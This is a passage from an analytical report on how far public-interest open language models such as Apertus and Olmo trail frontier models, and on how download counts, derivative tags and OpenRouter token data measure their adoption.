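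Even models that have a host can lack test results. Public AI serves the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5 through its chat site, but Artificial Analysis' *Public AI* page lists only the 8-billion version and has no index data for it. The host can also limit what a test measures. CloudPrice lists Apertus 70B at Public AI with a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 8,000 tokens, though the model can handle about 64,000. Any test with documents longer than the window will produce a score of zero, which may be why Apertus scored zero for long-context reasoning.

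The ECI leaves models out for a related reason. Epoch AI scores only models with enough public benchmark results, and small developers' models have fewer because fewer people test them. A missing score is therefore not evidence of how good a model is. Testers could avoid the problem by running the downloaded weights themselves, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but they would have to pay for the computing.

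### Estimated lags for Apertus 70B and Olmo 3.1

A model's lag can be estimated without an ECI score if other evidence places the model near one that has a score. The table makes these estimates using four models from Epoch AI's May 2026 table. A dash means the evidence makes that level unlikely.

| If the model is level with | ECI | First frontier model at that level | Apertus 70B, September 2025 | Olmo 3.1 32B Think, December 2025 |
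|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 125.52 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 30 months | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 127.53 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | 19 months | 22 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | 131.14 | o1-preview, September 2024 | – | 15 months |
| DeepSeek R1 | 139.86 | o1, December 2024 | – | 12 months |

The evidence for Apertus is better because its developers tested it alongside models that have ECI scores. According to The Decoder's summary of their technical report, Apertus 70B Instruct usually scored lower than Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and OLMo 2 32B on knowledge and logical reasoning, most clearly on complex reasoning. Llama 3.3's level is therefore a ceiling for Apertus, which is probably at least 19 months behind the frontier.

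If Apertus scored just 1.6 points below Llama 3.3, it would be level with the original GPT-4, and its lag would be 30 months instead of 19. The difference is so large because the best ECI score hardly rose between March 2023 and February 2024. Epoch AI's table has no score for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. If that model was the first to pass GPT-4, the lower figure would be 22 months. The 30-month lag is more likely. Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* describes the original 70B model as "well behind" open-weight models of similar size in the developers' own benchmarks, particularly in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

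Federico Magnolfi is head of natural language processing at Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds AI systems for clients. He told Swissinfo that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best US models when it came out. This is one practitioner's judgement, but it falls within the calculated range of 19 to 30 months. Artificialy uses Apertus in its own work, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the gap.

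Olmo 3.1 is harder to place because its results are uneven. The "Think" models in the Olmo family write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which helps with mathematics and coding, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*. Ettinger and colleagues report that Olmo 3 32B Think scored 96.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 72.5% on the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school competition. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model gets rewards for correct answers, raised the AIME score to 78.1% in Olmo 3.1. Artificial Analysis measured 77.3%, according to LLMBase, which supports the developers' figure.

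Judged on contest mathematics alone, Olmo 3.1 is probably near the early reasoning models. OpenAI released the first of those, o1-preview, in September 2024, and it's unlikely that any frontier model had done as well on such problems before then, so the lag would be 15 months at most. Olmo 3.1 does much less well on the Artificial Analysis scores. If all the unlabelled scores come from the same version, it is only about three points above OLMo 2 32B, a model nine months older that does not write out its reasoning.

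Both kinds of evidence fit within a lag of 12 to 22 months for Olmo 3.1, with 15 months as a reasonable middle value. The lag is 12 months if Olmo 3.1 is as capable overall as DeepSeek R1, and 22 months if it is no better than Llama 3.3 70B. Even 12 months is longer than the eight months by which DeepSeek-V3.2, then the best open-weight model, trailed the frontier on the day Olmo 3.1 came out.

No lag can be calculated on hard computer tasks, because the score was 0% and every earlier model scored at least that high.

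### Lag behind models of the same size

Most public-interest models are much smaller than frontier models, which explains part of their lag. Comparing them with models of similar size removes much of that effect.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released in September 2024, more than eleven months before Apertus, did better on most of the developers' tests. If Apertus is only as capable as Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in April 2024, it was 16 or 17 months behind models of its own size. It was 19 to 30 months behind the frontier, so more than half of that lag remains after allowing for size. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of size, because two models with 70 billion parameters may have had very different amounts of training.

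Nathan Lambert, a former member of the Olmo team who worked on post-training at Ai2, wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that the Olmo models were "obviously" far from the frontier, even compared with models of their own size. He also wrote that fully open post-training methods were about as far behind as they had ever been and falling further behind. One of the areas where he said other developers were improving quickly was training for agentic work, in which models carry out multi-step tasks. This is consistent with the zero on Terminal-Bench Hard.

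Some of the lag came from delays. According to Lambert, the team wanted to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, but it came out on 20 November. This probably added less than four or five months to the lag, because the team used some of the time to train a bigger model, and an earlier Olmo 3 would have had a lower score. Lambert also thinks Ai2 was too slow to respond to reasoning models, although it had already used similar training methods for Tülu 3 in late 2024.

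Scores also vary widely among fully open models. Codesota's *Apertus-70B-Instruct* page lists 77.6% for Apertus on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and 47.0% on MBPP+, a set of short programming exercises. Olmo 3 32B Think, which has fewer than half as many parameters, scored 96.1% on the much harder MATH problems. A large part of the difference is probably that Apertus Instruct doesn't work through a long chain of reasoning before answering.

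### Outside tests and what Apertus 1.5 changed

Independent trials of Apertus have been small, but they give a better idea of what its weaknesses mean for a user. In *Apertus tested*, Winkler tried the 70B model for the German technology publisher Heise soon after its release. The model gave a wrong founding date for Heise, mixed correct and incorrect statements about its magazines, and wrongly counted two letters "e" in "strawberry". When he asked in French for a way to search a list, it gave an excellent explanation and a working Python program. Winkler used only a handful of prompts, so his test doesn't show how common the errors are.

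Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus for ZüriCityGPT, its search tool that answers residents' questions about the city. The software finds relevant documents, and a language model writes an answer based on them. Liip's most important criterion is faithfulness, meaning how far the sources support every part of the answer. Josef Kruckenberg, who leads the agency's generative AI projects, told Swissinfo that Apertus was behind commercial models and that Liip had not used it for clients because it "wasn't ready yet".

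The Apertus team released version 1.5 on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS. Public AI explains that the team continued the pre-training of version 1.0, adding 2 trillion tokens of data for the 70B model and 4 trillion for the 8B model. Version 1.0 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the larger model's training data grew by only about an eighth. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists new abilities including understanding images and audio, better reasoning and instruction-following, and better use of outside software tools. The context window is four times as long, at 262,144 tokens, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* page. Benchmark results were due in the weeks after the release, according to the same page.

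Kruckenberg found that version 1.5 gave more useful answers, followed instructions better and was more likely to decline to answer when it lacked enough information. It was still behind on faithfulness, and he thought it too early to say how Liip could use it with clients. In one test the tool got the population of Zurich wrong partly because its search software had failed to pick the most recent source. A commercial model might have made the same mistake with the same document, because the trial tested the whole system and not just Apertus.

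Artificialy also saw considerable improvement in translation, vision and reasoning. Damiano Binaghi, its head of deep learning, told Swissinfo that Apertus was still not as good as other open-weight models at agentic work.

These reports show that the model improved, but not that its lag in months became shorter. Version 1.5 came out nearly eleven months after version 1.0, so to keep the same lag it has to match a frontier level from nearly eleven months later. If version 1.0 was level with GPT-4, a lag of 30 months, version 1.5 only needs to score slightly above GPT-4's 125.96 ECI points. If version 1.0 was level with Llama 3.3 70B, a lag of 19 months, version 1.5 would need to score above o1's 142.83 points. That is a rise of 15 points, and an extra eighth of training data is very unlikely to be enough to produce it. The two requirements differ so much because the frontier moved slowly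 in 2023 and very quickly at the end of 2024.

### Smaller languages

Apertus has the least to offer in English, the language of most general benchmarks. Its team put much of its effort into other languages. About 40% of the training data is not in English, compared with an estimated 10% for most current models, according to Swissinfo. The data covers more than 1,800 languages, including Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages.

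Although Llama 3.3 70B usually beat Apertus 70B Instruct on general knowledge and reasoning, The Decoder reported from the developers' paper that Apertus consistently beat it at translating between German and six written varieties of Romansh. Llama 3.3 was nine months old when Apertus came out and was never a frontier model, so the result does not show that Apertus translates Romansh better than the best commercial models.

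The model may also translate well into a language but be unable to hold a conversation in it. Winkler got a good translation into Romansh, but when he asked the model its name in Romansh, it answered in English that it didn't understand the question. He also tried Friulian and Ladin, two related languages from northern Italy. The model replied in Friulian to one question but treated another as meaningless, and in Ladin it kept repeating the same few sentences. Winkler suspects that there was too little training data in these languages, and notes that different settings might have helped.

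Artificialy often chooses Apertus over other models for clients' translations, especially between Switzerland's four national languages or for sensitive documents, Binaghi told Swissinfo. The firm's internal tests showed particularly good results in translation and multilingual conversation. A customer's preference is more useful evidence than a single prompt, but these tests are weaker evidence than a published comparison because Artificialy builds services on the model. A client that won't send sensitive documents to an American company may also prefer a model it can run itself, even if another one translates better.

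AI Singapore adapted Apertus and other models for SEA-LION, its project covering Southeast Asian languages. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that it chose Apertus because the model is one of the few that are truly open source, which matters to researchers who need to know exactly what data went into it. The choice is evidence that other developers value openness, but it is little evidence of how well Apertus handles Southeast Asian languages.

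Using so much multilingual data may also explain some of Apertus's weakness in English. If 40% of its 15 trillion training tokens are in other languages, about 9 trillion are in English. That is a third less than the 13.5 trillion in a typical model trained on the same number of tokens, with 10% in other languages. Many facts and skills carry over between languages, so the real loss is probably smaller.

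### What compliant data costs

Apertus also had less data to choose from because of the rules its developers set. Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. Most developers that respect these requests follow the file as it was when they collected the page. According to The Decoder, the Apertus team applied the opt-outs in place in January 2025 to all older data as well. If a newspaper opted out in 2024, for example, the team also removed copies of its articles collected in 2015. The team also filtered out copyrighted material without a permissive licence, personal information and toxic text.

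People who build on Apertus think these rules make it less capable. Teo told Swissinfo that a truly open-source model is unlikely to use some data, which affects its general capabilities. Binaghi called the effect a "slight quality gap" and thought the gain in national control over the technology made up for it. These are informed opinions, but neither man gave a measurement. Comparing Apertus with Llama can't isolate the effect, because the two models also differ in architecture, language mix and post-training.

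Apertus was also trained with an unusual method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the model's parameters. This makes the model less likely to memorise passages and repeat them word for word, which protects copyright holders and people whose details are in the data. It could also make exact facts harder to learn, and the effect on benchmark scores would look the same as the effect of missing web pages.

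Researchers could measure how respecting opt-outs affects scores by training two models of the same size, in the same way and on the same number of tokens. One would use the web data as collected, and the other would use only the data from sites that had not opted out. The effect would probably vary by subject. General knowledge appears on so many websites that losing some of them should make little difference, but specialised knowledge may be concentrated on the sites of a few publishers that have opted out. An average score could therefore hide a serious loss in a field such as medicine.

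The Olmo results suggest that open data alone doesn't explain how far Apertus 1.0 trails. Ai2 also publishes its training data, yet its OLMo 2 32B usually beat Apertus in the Swiss team's own tests with fewer than half as many parameters. This comparison doesn't measure how much removing opted-out pages lowered Apertus's scores, because Ai2 may not have removed the same pages.

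## Download and derivative counts

A model that trails the frontier by two years may still find users if it is free, runs on their own computers or translates Romansh well. People usually judge how many users an open model has by its downloads from Hugging Face. These counts are public and cover both public-interest and company models. But they measure requests for files, which can come from a person, a test script or a server that restarts every hour.

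### What counts as a download

A large model on Hugging Face may have dozens of files. To avoid counting each one, the company counts requests for a single small file, usually config.json, which holds the model's settings. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every request for this file adds one to the total, including HEAD requests, which retrieve a file's details without downloading it. A program that already has the model and only checks for a newer version can therefore count as a new download.

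The public count also includes repeat requests from the same user. A publisher who wants to know how many different people downloaded a model has to pay for request logs, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. The count can be much higher than the number of people because software companies run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and a test that loads a model can add a download each time. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite warns researchers that VPNs, virtual machines without a fixed internet address and the removal of spam also affect the count. AI World, a site that charts data about AI, points out that some people download a model repeatedly just to raise its count.

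Download counts can also understate use. A company may download a model once and serve thousands of employees from that copy. Cloud services keep their own copies, and some users get models from other libraries, such as ModelScope. *The ATOM Report* lists all of these as limits of its data. There's no reason to expect these undercounts to cancel out the extra downloads from tests. Tests mostly use small models, which are quick and cheap to run, while a single download that serves a whole organisation is more likely to involve a model in serious use.

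Even a model's all-time download total can fall. A user recorded these totals daily and posted the results on Hugging Face's forum in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026). Between 8 and 13 June, the total for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's fell by 10%. A Hugging Face employee replied that this was a known issue. Hugging Face tells researchers that its counts are less reliable for detailed rankings or absolute comparisons. A 10% lead between two models therefore means little, though a sixtyfold lead almost certainly reflects a real difference.

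### Ai2's share of language model downloads

Nathan Lambert, the former Olmo team member, and Florian Brand wrote *The ATOM Report*, which counts downloads of about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026. It excludes image generators and models that only turn text into numbers for searching. Hugging Face gave them past monthly figures for six large developers: Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Since July 2025, the two have also run a program that records total downloads for every public model each day.

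The table shows their counts for several developers, along with the total for Apertus that Swissinfo reported.

| Models | Downloads | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen | 942.1 million | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Meta's Llama | 476.0 million | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| NVIDIA | 30.7 million | August 2025 to 27 March 2026 |
| Ai2 | 14.8 million | August 2025 to 27 March 2026 |
| EleutherAI's Pythia-160m | 13.4 million | all time, to 23 May 2026 |
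| IBM | 8.6 million | August 2025 to 27 March 2026 |
| Apertus | over 4 million | first year, from September 2025 |

Ai2's downloads equal 0.7% of the 2.04 billion in the regional totals of *The ATOM Report*, but this understates its share because the totals cover 29 months and Ai2's figure covers only eight. Removing the 339 million downloads from before March 2025 raises the share to about 0.9%, which is still too low because the remaining total starts five months before Ai2's figure.

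A better estimate from the published numbers is that Ai2 received between about 1% and 1.6% of downloads from September 2025 to March 2026. In September 2025, Qwen had 325.4 million downloads and Llama had 323.7 million. By March 2026 they had gained 769 million between them. OpenAI's open-weight models gained another 79 million after their release in August 2025. Adding NVIDIA, IBM and Ai2 brings the total to 902 million, and Ai2's share of that is 1.6%. This is an upper limit because the total leaves out DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and others. For the lower limit, at most 1.4 billion of the 2.04 billion downloads came after September 2025, since Qwen and Llama already had 649 million by then, and Ai2's share of 1.4 billion is about 1%.

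| Total used for comparison | Downloads | Ai2's share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 2.04 billion | 0.7% |
| Since March 2025 | 1.70 billion | 0.9% |
| Since September 2025, largest possible total | 1.39 billion | about 1% |
| Since August 2025, only the developers with known gains | 0.90 billion | 1.6% |

Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the data before July 2025 but not from the later data, which includes all of Ai2's. Their description of the method also gives a total of over 3 billion downloads for the same 1,500 models and period, without explaining the difference from 2.04 billion. With the larger total, Ai2's share over the whole period would be below 0.5%. Ai2 had somewhere around 1% of language model downloads in late 2025 and early 2026, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

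Newer figures are even harder to compare. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Alibaba's open-weight models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. That is about 500 million a month for Alibaba. *The ATOM Report* counted 153.6 million for Qwen in February, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Use may have grown quickly, but the newer figure may also include kinds of model that the report leaves out.

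### Which developers the regional totals include

The total of 2.04 billion downloads combines 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe. Lambert and Brand assign each developer to a region by the location of its headquarters. Their European list consists of Hugging Face, which makes the SmolLM family of small models, and the French company Mistral. It doesn't include Apertus or EuroLLM.

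Adding Apertus would raise Europe's share only from 8.0% to 8.2%, even if all of its four million downloads had come before March 2026. The omission matters more for interpreting the European figure, which covers two companies and none of Europe's publicly funded models. The decline in Europe's share in *The ATOM Report* mostly reflects Mistral losing ground to Qwen.

The mapping also leaves out Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so their national models belong to no region. It groups Ai2 with Meta and Google under the United States. The regional figures don't separate companies from nonprofits and states, so the share of public-interest models has to be calculated one developer at a time.

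### Why a download isn't a user

EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that began as an online volunteer community. Its Pythia-160m, released in 2023, is one of a set of models for studying how language models learn. It has 160 million parameters, 1/200 as many as the larger Olmo 3, and writes too poorly to be useful as a chatbot. Yet it has 13.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all of Ai2's models together gained in eight months.

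Programmers often check that their software can handle a type of model by loading the smallest one of that type. *The ATOM Report* suggests that this testing inflates the download counts of small models with unusual designs, and it probably explains many downloads of EleutherAI's Pythia. Researchers who study how language models work internally also load Pythia repeatedly. This research is real use, and EleutherAI built Pythia for it, but it doesn't bring EleutherAI's choices to the public. Ai2's smallest models may gain downloads in the same way.

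The problem is more extreme for models that don't write text. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report, lists 1.55 billion downloads in seven months for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that programs use to compare the meanings of sentences. Hugging Face had 13 million registered users in 2025, so that is about 120 downloads per user. People can download most models without an account, but machines probably made most of the requests.

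Download totals reveal little about use, even for a chat model such as Apertus, which has been downloaded four million times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Swissinfo that he knew of at least 70 deployments outside the project, or one for about every 57,000 downloads. There are surely others he hasn't heard of, but even a thousand deployments would mean 4,000 downloads for each. Lavrovsky takes the total as a sign of worldwide interest in open-source AI, which is a more careful claim than saying that Apertus has four million users.

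In February 2026, Qwen averaged 5.5 million downloads a day, more than Apertus is known to have had in its entire first year. Tests and repeat requests inflate both counts, but Qwen would still have more downloads even if its count were inflated ten times as much as Apertus's.

Lambert and Brand argue that downloads still follow the same trends as other usage data. That holds for the rise of Chinese models, but not for every developer. Llama gained 152 million downloads between September 2025 and March 2026, even though its share of traffic among the leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had already fallen to zero. Older software and old tests keep downloading a model long after most people have moved to a newer one. A public-interest model's download total could therefore keep growing while it loses users.

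### The whole of Hugging Face, without the repeats

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to remove some of this noise. It counts at most one download per user per day for each model and leaves out models with fewer than 200 downloads. Its data covers 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, across 851,000 models of every kind, including those that generate images or recognise speech.

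The count still included repeated requests from test programs, since a program can return every day. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads Meta's small OPT-125M during its tests, although hardly anyone uses that model. The team therefore also limited the count to each model's first year after release, assuming that people usually have a better option by then. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* found the same main trends with a six-month limit.

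Longpre and colleagues found that control over the most popular models spread across more developers and then began to concentrate again. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads, and the 100 most popular developers had over 90%. By 2025, developers outside the top 20 had more than half. The team also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every developer's share, which is higher when a few developers have most of the downloads. The index fell steeply until early 2024 and rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew.

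The shares by type of developer look encouraging for people who hope that ordinary users will shape AI.

| Type of developer | Share of downloads up to 2022 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual users without an organisation | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| Communities | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofits | 4.7% | 5.4% |

Nonprofits, universities and communities together had 24% of all model downloads in 2025, while Ai2 had 1% of language model downloads. The two figures are not directly comparable because the 24% includes every kind of model, such as university tools for labelling photographs. Models that generate text made up only about a fifth of downloads that year.

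Many of the individuals and communities also don't train models from scratch. Some convert other developers' models into formats that run on ordinary computers. Three organisations that mainly do this, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22% of downloads of recent models. When someone downloads Qwen from lmstudio-community, the download counts for lmstudio-community, but Alibaba chose how the model behaves. The growth of these organisations shows that more people are distributing models, which affects who can use them, but the organisations have little effect on the models' values.

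Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by crediting each download to the developer of the original model. Developers outside the top 20 still had more than half of the downloads. This is better evidence that smaller developers matter, but if the person who uploaded a copy didn't record the original model, that person kept the credit. The smaller developers' share therefore partly reflects poor record-keeping.

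The filters also change which large developer appears to be ahead. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of the filtered downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. In September 2025, *The ATOM Report* gave Qwen at least two and a half times as many raw downloads as DeepSeek. The two comparisons cover different periods and types of model, and the first excludes other people's repackaged copies of Qwen from Alibaba's count. But the reversal suggests that repeated requests for Qwen's small models make up much of its lead in raw downloads.

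Public-interest models barely appear in this data. Switzerland ranks eighth among countries in downloads of recent models, with 0.2%. But the data ends in August 2025, just before the release of Apertus, so that share belongs to other Swiss developers.

Hugging Face (2026) is probably wrong to say, in its spring report on open models, that the 200 most downloaded models account for 49.6% of all downloads, a figure that is often repeated. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for a much larger group of 2,875 models, made up of the 200 most popular models of each week over 265 weeks. Hugging Face seems to have confused the weekly 200 with the whole group. Downloads are still very concentrated, since 2,875 models are fewer than 0.2% of those on the site.

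### Comparing models of the same size and age

Small models get more downloads than large ones because they are cheaper to run, and old models have had more time to collect them. *The ATOM Report* introduces the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to correct for both. It sorts models into seven groups by number of parameters. It then takes a model's downloads a certain number of days after release, and divides them by the downloads of the tenth most popular model in its group at the same age:

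RAM = downloads of the model after *t* days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model of similar size after *t* days

A RAM of 1 means a model is level with the tenth-ranked model of its size. Lambert and Brand use the tenth-ranked model instead of the average because a few very popular models would distort an average. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had 10.3 million downloads after 90 days and a RAM of 21.7. The much larger DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads and a RAM of 0.59.

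*The ATOM Report* gives no RAM for Olmo or Apertus, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate for Olmo 3 32B Think. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 3, with 30 billion parameters, had 5.9 million downloads after 90 days and a RAM of 4.08, which implies that a model of 10 to 50 billion parameters needs about 1.45 million downloads in its first 90 days to score 1. That is about a quarter of the 5.6 million downloads that all of Ai2's models together averaged per 90 days. Olmo 3 32B Think could have reached that share in the weeks after its release, but Ai2 also publishes other large models, and most downloads go to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Its RAM was therefore probably below 1.

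Apertus 70B can do quite well on this measure because its group, 50 to 100 billion parameters, has fewer popular models. Meta's Llama 3 70B, the tenth-ranked model in the group, had only 3.4 million downloads by May 2026, so the target after one year can't be higher than that. The four million downloads for Apertus cover both the 8-billion and 70-billion versions, and Swissinfo doesn't report the split. If a quarter were for the 70B model, its RAM after a year would be at least about 0.3, and if half were, at least about 0.6. Apertus accounts for a tiny share of all open-model downloads, but the 70B version may not be far outside the top ten among the few models that need the same expensive hardware. RAM uses raw downloads, though, which include tests and repeat requests.

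### Derivatives and the tag that records them

A developer can also reach people through derivatives. If a hospital adapts Apertus, a Swiss model, and publishes the result, its patients may be using Apertus without knowing it. On Hugging Face, the base_model tag in a model's description names the model it came from.

For the models it tracks, *The ATOM Report* counts new derivatives with more than five downloads, leaving out copies only converted to run on home computers. Qwen's share of these rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11% over a slightly shorter period, and Google's Gemma had about 10%. Chinese models had 70% in total and European ones 4%, which leaves about 5% for all other American developers, including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Microsoft, IBM and Ai2. Ai2's share isn't published, but it must be smaller than that.

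Estimates of the total number of Qwen derivatives differ by a factor of almost three:

- Hugging Face counted over 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 if every model that uses the Qwen tag is included.
- Its report of August 2026 gave 151,448, according to Constellation Research, a technology research firm.
- Alibaba put the number above 300,000, Fortune reported in the same month.

Lavrovsky knew of just over a hundred derivatives of Apertus after a year. Hugging Face's August report found that Qwen gained 180 to 210 a day, more than Apertus gained in its first year. The two counts may use different rules, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

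Many derivatives involve no change to a model's behaviour. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the links between 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One of its examples is IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 derivatives. Developers made 18 of these directly from IBM's model, of which 13 are only compressed copies and five were trained further. The remaining 128 all derive from two of those five. The count of 146 is therefore a poor measure of how many people built something new with Granite.

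The tag also misses many links. Uploaders add it themselves, and Laufer and colleagues found that a third of models had no model card. The tag can list several parents for a merged model, and in those cases Longpre and colleagues credited only the first. Companies that adapt a model for their own use rarely publish the result, so those models aren't counted. The tag also doesn't record when a developer uses another's training data or methods, which is one of the main ways a fully open developer such as Ai2 might influence others.

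The tag also doesn't show how many people use each derivative. A student's experiment with six downloads counts once, and so does AI Singapore's version of Apertus, whether it serves a few researchers or people across Southeast Asia.

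## Traffic records, user counts and surveys

Download and derivative counts show that people obtained a model, but not how much text it processed. Companies that run models for customers know this because they charge by the token, but most keep the figures private. The main exception is OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

### The OpenRouter study

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), by a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used OpenRouter's records of more than 100 trillion tokens. For each request, the records give the time, the model, the company that ran it, the number of tokens in the prompt and answer, and details such as whether the model used outside tools. The researchers never saw the text itself. They inferred what people used the models for from labels that a Google classifier gave to about 0.25% of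 prompts, based on the first 1,000 characters of each.

The study found that open-weight models had reached about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Their share averaged about 27% over the 13 months to November 2025, split almost equally between Chinese models and those from elsewhere. The study counts any model with downloadable weights as open, so Olmo is in the same group as Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models.

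Open-weight models have since gained a larger share of OpenRouter's traffic. The later figures come from Dirac's *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), which charts OpenRouter's daily data, and *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), an analysis by the venture capitalist Tunguz.

| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Tokens included | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
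| November 2024 to November 2025, average | 27% | all | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| Late 2025 | about a third | all | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| March 2026 | 40% | ten largest developers | Dirac |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% | ten largest developers | Dirac |
| Summer 2026 | 69% | models named in the data | Tunguz |

All these figures come from one platform, so they aren't independent evidence. Dirac also classifies each developer as open or closed, so it counts a company that makes both kinds of model entirely as one or the other. But Dirac used the same method in March and June, so the rise between those months is probably real.

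OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group. Its records don't include people who use ChatGPT's own app, and a company with a direct contract with OpenAI or Anthropic has little reason to go through a third party. People who use OpenRouter often want to compare models or switch between them, which makes them more likely than most to try an open one. Aubakirova and colleagues list enterprise use, models that people host themselves and closed internal systems as outside the scope of their data. The data therefore leave out most use of the big commercial chatbots, as well as the newsroom in Basel that runs Apertus on its own computers.

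People who repeat the finding often leave out these limits. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open-source software, wrote in 2026 that open models "power roughly a third of real-world AI usage". According to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, Mozilla's analysis drew on the OpenRouter dataset, so its figure almost certainly refers to the same third of usage on that one platform. Tunguz, who is enthusiastic about open models, writes that they still make up only a fraction of all AI use. Mozilla also estimates that open models take only 4% of revenue, because they are cheap and token prices vary between models.

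Aubakirova and colleagues report that over half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling, where a model's character and refusals affect the user much more than they do when it is fixing a program. The labels for type of use come only from users who agreed to share data in return for a discount. If people who write stories for fun care more about price than companies do, the reported share of role-play would be too high.

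### Which developers get the tokens

A large share for open models does not necessarily mean that public-interest models have any share. The ten open-weight developers with the most tokens in the study are all companies.

| Developer | Tokens, November 2024 to November 2025 (trillions) | Share of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 14.37 | 42.5% |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5.59 | 16.5% |
| Meta | 3.96 | 11.7% |
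| Mistral | 2.92 | 8.6% |
| OpenAI | 1.65 | 4.9% |
| MiniMax | 1.26 | 3.7% |
| Z.ai | 1.18 | 3.5% |
| TNG | 1.13 | 3.3% |
| Moonshot | 0.92 | 2.7% |
| Google | 0.82 | 2.4% |

Any developer missing from the list, including Ai2 and the Apertus team, therefore processed fewer than 0.82 trillion tokens, which is less than 2.4% of open-weight traffic and less than about 1% of all traffic.

TNG, a German consulting firm, is the most surprising name in the table because it is far smaller than the others and does not train large models from scratch. Its best-known models merge the parameters of several DeepSeek models. A small developer can therefore attract real traffic, but TNG did so with a model whose behaviour came mostly from DeepSeek.

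*The ATOM Report* gives more recent token shares, using a separate monthly series that OpenRouter supplied. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the tokens and Xiaomi had 27.2%. Meta's share had fallen to zero from 37.4% a year earlier. The combined share of Chinese developers rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in 14 months.

These percentages cover only the ten most-used open models in each month. Meta's zero means that no Llama model made the top ten, but people may still have sent Llama billions of tokens. The series also undercounts developers whose use is spread over many models that miss the list. A model's share of the top ten is larger than its share of all open-weight traffic. This may partly explain why Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash alone had 27.2%, while Aubakirova and colleagues found that no model had more than 25% of open-weight tokens in late 2025. The later date of Xiaomi's figure may also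 explain part of the difference.

The series shows only that no public-interest model had a noticeable presence among the ten leaders. The current ranking is no more informative. In OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, with data to 9 September 2026, Tencent's Hy4 preview is first with 19.7 trillion tokens and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 is tenth with 3.27 trillion. Eight of the ten models come from Chinese companies, and the other two from OpenAI and NVIDIA. A model outside the top ten must have less than 4% of the platform's traffic, but it could have three trillion tokens or none. The ranking also leaves out requests that users or apps keep private.

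### Olmo's traffic on OpenRouter

The evidence for Olmo is more direct, because OpenRouter's pages for individual models have shown how many tokens each one processed in a day. Copies of these pages from early 2026 give figures for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, both while it was free and after its host began charging, and for Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which does not write out its reasoning.

| Model | Month, 2026 | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Prompt | Reasoning | Answer | Total per day |
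|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | January | free | 7.46 million | 5.13 million | 0.83 million | 13.4 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | February | $0.20 / $0.60 | 0.89 million | 0 | 0.34 million | 1.2 million |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | March | $0.15 / $0.50 | 0.14 million | 0.96 million | 0.14 million | 1.2 million |

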